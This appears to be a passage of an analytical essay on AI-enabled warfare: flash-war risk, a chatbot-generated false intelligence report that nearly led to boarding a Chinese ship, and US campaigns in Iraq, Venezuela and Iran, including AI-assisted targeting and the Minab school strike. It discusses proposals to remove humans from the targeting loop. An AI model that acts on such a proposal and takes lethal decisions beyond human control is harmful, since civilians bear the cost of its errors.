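Governments that expect decapitation prepare for it, which makes the problem worse. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its missile forces could retaliate even if a strike had killed the leadership. Any country can do something similar more cheaply by giving local commanders their orders in advance. If an attacker then kills or cuts off the leadership, nobody is left who can cancel those orders.

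Germany in 1945 is a good counterexample. Hitler would not surrender, but he died on 30 April, and representatives of his successor, Karl Dönitz, signed a surrender a week later. Removing a leader can help when that leader is the obstacle to peace and the successor has the authority to make it. But Hitler had chosen Dönitz as his successor, and Allied armies already held most of the country.

AI might also make paralysis more selective. American nuclear planners in the 1970s prepared options that would spare the Soviet leadership so that someone would be left to negotiate with. Software that had mapped an enemy's networks could, in principle, cut the links between a government and its missile units while leaving open the lines it would need to discuss terms. This is probably the most promising answer to the surrender problem, but the attacker would need to know which officials could deliver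 a surrender, and here again it may have misread the people involved.

The false messages that Ullman and Wade recommended could make it harder for an enemy to surrender, a difficulty they did not foresee. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude and fooled few people. Better forgeries might cause serious confusion for a day or two, but soldiers who have learned to distrust them may also ignore a genuine order to stop fighting.

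### When both sides are fast

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons and is now at CNAS, considered what happens when both sides get faster, not just the attacker. His 2018 book *Army of None* draws a warning from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, then recovered most of the loss.

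A "flash war" would be the military version of a stock market flash crash. One side's drone makes a move that the other side's software classifies as an attack. The software fires back, the first side's systems respond, and the fighting escalates before any officer has worked out how it began. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but rival armies have no common authority that could halt them both.

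Johnson's article gives a more general reason for concern, taken from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, where each part reacts immediately to the others, a failure spreads before people can contain it. If the system is also complex, nobody can predict how the failure will spread. Two opposing networks of autonomous weapons would probably be both tightly coupled and complex, and neither side could test beforehand how the networks would interact.

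A flash war would be useless for coercion. An attacker makes an enemy yield by threatening worse harm and promising to stop if the enemy complies. Neither government could credibly make that threat or promise while its own systems were escalating without its consent.

The danger of accidental war is easy to exaggerate. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades without starting a war by accident. Officers can also call back ships, crewed aircraft and some drones before they attack, though they can almost never call back a missile after launch. The risk is greatest in cyber attacks and between swarms already in contact. Speed would also bring the most benefit there in hyperwar, Allen and Husain's term for near-instant combat between machines. A military could limit its software in those cases to defensive fire, but Lacey's rule that humans should leave the decision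 loop altogether would remove that safeguard.

Competition also reduces the benefit of speed, because rapidity in the 1996 sense is relative. If an American cycle falls from six hours to one while the enemy's falls from twelve hours to two, the United States is still twice as fast, but both sides have less time to notice a mistake.

Scharre thinks this kind of catching up is under way. In his 2026 essay, he describes the United States and China as roughly level in AI technology. He says Chinese models are only months behind, partly because Chinese companies train them on the output of American models. He expects every military and armed group to get tools like those the United States used against Iran.

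The United States is in a worse position with drones. Scharre puts Ukraine's production at four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Defending against drones is also expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times the price of an Iranian Shahed drone, which is about $35,000. At these prices, a weaker country can also afford concurrency.

The war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when both armies can find and hit targets quickly. Scharre reports that constant drone surveillance has made it hard for either side to gather forces for an attack. This has slowed the war but has not paralysed either army.

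Scharre wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips, so that a US lead of three months might become one of eighteen, and he wants the armed forces to use the time to reorganise around AI. He does not conclude that the United States should slow down, and advocates of hyperwar would agree with most of his proposals. But an eighteen-month lead is a poor basis for a doctrine that needs the enemy to be slower, and Scharre warns the Pentagon that "speed alone won't be enough".

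### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to assess the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's account. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. People planned the interception, armed personnel prepared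 to board, and aircraft took off.

Officials caught the error just before the operation, when they "dug deeper" into the report and found that AI had helped produce it, according to CNN's account as reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, apparently a misreading of the same passage. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, and nobody has publicly identified the chatbot.

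The published accounts contain no evidence that speed caused the mistake. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) does report a warning from CNN's sources that pressure to produce intelligence faster could in future lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without checking them.

The incident was also not a flash war, because only one side's software was involved and people approved each step. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) stresses that the model worked under direct human supervision. The incident fits Johnson's argument better, because the chatbot misinterpreted its source material and a human in the loop passed the mistake on in a format that readers were used to trusting.

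One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That may overstate the danger, because a similar American mistake in 1993, made without AI, infuriated China but did not lead to fighting. American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. The slow pace in 1993 left time for an inspection, but in 2026 officials had only the time it took to get a boarding party into position, and they needed nearly all of it.

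## How the idea fared in Iraq in 2003 and in Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Advocates and critics of AI-enabled war disagree on three points: whether slow decisions held Rapid Dominance back, whether striking faster breaks an enemy's will, and whether human checks can keep pace with machines that propose targets. Three American campaigns offer evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, before its military had such machines. In 2026 it seized the president of Venezuela in one night, then bombed Iran for more than five weeks, using AI to help choose targets.

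### Iraq

The Pentagon never formally adopted Shock and Awe, but the people running the war knew it well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Happened to Shock and Awe?* (2003) reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had recommended the doctrine to his predecessor in 1999. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some of Ullman's ideas had gone into the war plan. Shortly before the invasion, military officials told the New York Times to expect 3,000 guided bombs and missiles in the first 48 hours.

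The full air campaign began on 21 March. In four days the coalition dropped about 2,000 guided weapons, or 500 a day, a third of the advertised rate. The bombs wrecked government and military sites in Baghdad, though planners tried to spare civilian infrastructure. Saddam Hussein's government did not surrender, and ground troops took Baghdad after 20 days.

Ullman said that this was not his doctrine. He would have directly attacked the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, and the ruling Baath Party's organisation across the country. But his account of the targets was inconsistent. In January 2003 he told CBS that the attackers would "take the city down" by cutting off its power and water, and at another point he said the aim was to do minimum damage to civilian infrastructure. This makes it hard to say what would have been a fair test of the doctrine.

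Ullman gave two reasons why the shock fell short. Neither was slow staff work, so faster software would not have solved either problem. On 19 March the CIA passed on a tip about Saddam's whereabouts, and two stealth aircraft bombed a compound in Baghdad but missed him. Ullman argued that acting on the tip started the war before all the forces were in place. Because of that quick decision, the campaign's attacks no longer began all at once. He also blamed a pause to see whether Iraqi generals would refuse to fight, though Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, denied that there was any pause.

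The magazine argues that the bombing worked anyway. Air power demolished the Republican Guard divisions on the road to Baghdad, and their officers said afterwards that it had drained the army's will to resist. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defense analyst John Arquilla thinks the bombing of cities and infrastructure did little for ground forces that were already advancing well. The two accounts are partly about different targets, so both could be right. Even by the magazine's account, the bombing broke only the soldiers' will. Saddam went into hiding without ordering a surrender, and an insurgency followed.

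### Venezuela

The raid on Venezuela is the case that best supports the idea of rapid paralysis. American forces attacked Caracas and the surrounding region at about 2 a.m. on 3 January 2026. They captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, within two and a half hours. The attack killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban security personnel and two civilians, and injured seven American soldiers.

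The Venezuelan state then largely gave in. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Her government freed hundreds of political prisoners, began privatising the oil industry and let Washington take control of its finances and foreign policy. In December Trump boasted that the United States had won the war "in one day", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

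Venezuela first suffered functional paralysis, when its defences failed to stop the raid. Rodríguez and the generals then showed something close to a broken will, because they still had an army and chose not to use it. The raid also avoided the surrender problem, because it left in place a successor whom the army and police would obey.

Speed was only one of the causes. Before the attack, the United States had put Venezuela under months of slow pressure, building up forces in the region from the previous September and blockading Venezuelan oil from 10 December. Maduro's colleagues also lost fairly little by conceding, because most of them kept their positions. In Pape's terms, they had much less to gain from resisting than a government that expects to be overthrown.

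It is unclear what AI contributed. In an article, the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, claims that planners used Palantir software to work out Maduro's routines. It says they also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search intercepted conversations for rifts in the Venezuelan chain of command and to simulate versions of the raid. These claims are unconfirmed, and the article is unreliable about Iran. It says a drone killed the supreme leader on his way to dawn prayers, but the campaign began in mid-morning. If the claims about Venezuela are true, AI helped mainly with months of preparation. They would not show that quicker decisions on the night decided the raid's outcome.

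### The opening blow against Iran

The United States and Israel came close to applying the stun-grenade model to a whole country when they attacked Iran at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time on 28 February 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons of ‘Epic Fury’*, they acted on intelligence about the exact location of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the strikes killed him. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* that American cyber and space forces moved first, to blind Iran's "ability to see, communicate, and respond". More than 100 aircraft followed in one synchronised wave.

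American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, called this "nearly double the scale" of the 2003 Shock and Awe strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026). Over about four days, the difference seems to disappear. The newspaper reports nearly 2,000 targets hit and just over 2,000 munitions used in the first 100 hours in Iran, about as many guided weapons as the coalition dropped on Iraq in four days. These counts are uncertain, however. Caine spoke of "tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance" in the first 57 hours, which contradicts the newspaper's figure unless he was counting something broader.

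Official totals show how the pace changed. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed about 6,000 targets by 12 March, the thirteenth day. The sheet for 28 March, the twenty-ninth day, listed more than 11,000. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 after 38 days. The rates below are approximate because most of these totals are minimums, and they exclude Israel's strikes.

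| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 min 26 s |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 417 | 3 min 27 s |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 313 | 4 min 36 s |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 | 6 min 29 s |

Arquilla calculates that, at an average of 500 targets a day, each received just under three minutes of analysis, "a terrible rush" for the person approving the strike. That would be true only if one person reviewed every target in turn. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had 72 minutes per target, even on the first day. The official totals do not show how many people reviewed targets or how much of the work they had finished before the war.

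The pace fell by more than three-quarters over the campaign, which suggests that decision speed was not the main limit after the first day. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported that by 11 March Trump was saying there was "practically nothing left to target". The United States was also depleting its weapons stocks. Outside the Beltway's *What the Iran War Has Taught Us* quotes the strategist Eliot Cohen's estimate that the war used up more than a quarter of American stocks of some key munitions.

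### What Maven and Claude did

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for militant hideouts. By 2026 it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare, an officer could pick a target on the screen, see which unit was best placed to strike it, and receive a proposed plan covering the weapon and direction of attack. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems to do this.

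The military added Claude to Maven in late 2024. Officers could then ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After a strike, the combined system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Ullman and Wade's chain from sensor to shooter and back was now largely in place, and people still gave the order to fire.

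Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the opening attack. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post, which the paper cites, reported only that the system had suggested "hundreds of targets", supplied coordinates and ranked them. Caine said the attack resulted from "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets.

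These accounts are compatible if people had built most of the list beforehand and the software updated and reordered it. In that case, AI explains little about the size of the first strikes. American planners had organised simultaneous opening strikes in 1991 and 2003 without it. The military had also spent the previous 30 days moving aircraft, ships and munitions into the region, and no targeting program could have shortened that buildup by much.

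AI probably mattered more once the fighting had started and the prepared list began to go out of date. Cooper said on 11 March that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds", referring to steps such as sifting data rather than whole strikes. B-2 bombers from the United States still took 37 hours to make the round trip.

The best evidence that the faster cycle helped is the fall in Iranian attacks. Caine reported on 10 March that ballistic missile attacks had fallen 90 per cent since the start of the war and drone attacks 83 per cent. The bombing had destroyed launchers and command posts faster than Iran could replace them, though Iran may also have fired less to save its weapons for a long war.

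Iran was not paralysed, however, and hit back on the first day even though Khamenei was dead. In early March Cooper counted more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones fired by Iran. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) puts the totals by the ceasefire on 8 April at more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones. Even if the two counts define missiles differently, Iran seems to have fired more after the opening days than during them.

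Some of Iran's fire was accurate. Drones destroyed a $500 million American missile-defence radar in Jordan in the first days of March. The Chinese company MizarVision had been publishing satellite images of American bases, with aircraft and air defences labelled by AI, and Iran later hit several of the sites shown. Although the United States had much better software, Iran could find large, fixed targets using free images.

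### The school at Minab

On the first day, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime. Arquilla puts the death toll at 150, including 120 children, and Klare puts it at more than 170, most of them students. A more detailed count lists 156 dead, also including 120 children.

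The school building had once been part of the base. According to Klare, Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that American intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use years earlier, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was human error and probably not the new technology, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated coordinates. Arquilla agrees that the data were old but blames both people and machines, since nobody checked a recent satellite image.

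The missile hit the school less than two hours after the campaign began, so the building was almost certainly on the target list beforehand. If Caine is right about how long that list took, planners had months to notice that the building was a school. That makes it doubtful that the Air Force's obsession with tempo caused the mistake, as Arquilla argues. Still, a list of more than 1,000 targets is more work to recheck than a short one, and officers may have assumed that the system had already done so.

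Human checks could have kept pace in Iran. If each target took a trained analyst an hour to check, 1,000 targets a day would require 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts, a small number for a military with about 50,000 people deployed around the Middle East. According to Arquilla, the Air Force eventually wants to reach 1,000 targets an hour, which would require 3,000 analysts on the same shifts. At that rate, American forces with enough aircraft and bombs would have finished the whole 38-day target list in 13 hours.

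More analysts would not have saved the school if they had all relied on the same old map. A check is useful only if it draws on separate information, such as a new photograph, and the person making it is willing to disagree with the machine. Kane and Chaudhry expect automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, to be strong with language models, which describe targets fluently and give precise coordinates. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

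Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that the current form of oversight cannot survive targeting at machine speed, and wants allied governments to redesign it. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. Summers wants governments to decide now which of these judgements must stay with people, and to use AI to improve the checks as well as the targeting. For bombing planned in advance, this is more practical than Lacey's proposal to remove people from the loop.

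### Whether Iran gave in

Khamenei's death did not end Iranian resistance. His son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. By July a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions, and it was unclear how much power Mojtaba had, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). An essay in Small Wars Journal argues that Israel's targeted killings have long followed the same pattern, with each dead commander replaced by another. Removing a leader sometimes works, as it did in Venezuela. But Maduro's successors could keep their jobs by cooperating, whereas on the first day of the war Trump had urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

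Iran's most effective response was to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. It needed only mines, drones and small boats to do this, and the United States had destroyed much of Iran's conventional navy without reopening the strait. The closure raised oil prices, which put pressure on Trump before the November elections.

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. In June the two governments signed a memorandum committing them to 60 days of talks. It offered Iran reconstruction funds and eventual sanctions relief, according to WNYC's *JD Vance arrives in Switzerland for talks with Iran*. These terms fell far short of the unconditional surrender Trump had demanded. Mojtaba Khamenei approved the memorandum despite having "a different view", and claimed that Trump had sought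 it out of weakness (Ben Ari, 2026, *Mojtaba Khamenei breaks silence on US deal*).

Fighting resumed on 8 July after attacks on tankers. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to further talks (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). The United States now wanted much less than surrender. It asked Iran to promise publicly not to attack ships and to open the Strait of Hormuz without tolls (The Straits Times, *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that American forces bombed Iran for nearly two weeks and then paused, with the strait still effectively closed.

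The smaller demand in July, backed by another round of bombing, also failed. This weakens the explanation that Iran held out only because Trump had asked for everything. Still, the July demand may have seemed larger to Iran's leaders, since control of the strait was their main bargaining chip.

By September negotiators were discussing a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). Edwards reported in *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open* (2026) that Trump turned down an Iranian offer later that month but kept talking.

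There was still no settlement on 4 December. Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and tankers were still being attacked, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The strait was partly open, and the US Navy had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out of the Gulf in recent months. The blockade had turned back 163 vessels. Trump argued that it was hurting Iran's economy so much that he needed neither more strikes nor a deal.

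Arquilla concludes that strategic air power, even with AI, "failed yet again". His earlier essay, *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026), argues that AI raised the number of strikes the military could carry out and officials took that for progress, but an enemy that can think will disperse and disguise what it has left and hit back. He sees more promise in drones that support troops at the front, as in Ukraine. The Stimson Center calls the failure to win unconditional surrender easily predictable, because the war was optional for the United States but existential for Iran.

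Officials who call the campaign a success point to what it destroyed. After four days of bombing, Hegseth called the results "incredible" and "historic". That is a reasonable claim when measured by damage to Iran's armed forces. By late March, American forces had damaged or sunk more than 150 vessels, and Iranian missile fire had fallen sharply. Cohen accepts that the war showed American tactical skill but calls the strategic performance "nothing short of appalling", partly because it alienated allies.

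Arquilla is more convincing on whether Iran yielded. The case against AI itself is weaker, because nobody knows how the same campaign would have gone without it, and AI may have saved American lives by helping to destroy launchers sooner. The evidence that pressure influenced Iran at all comes mostly from the blockade, the slow method that Ullman and Wade called Decay and Default. Iranian officials told Reuters in September that they recognised the economic cost of a long confrontation.
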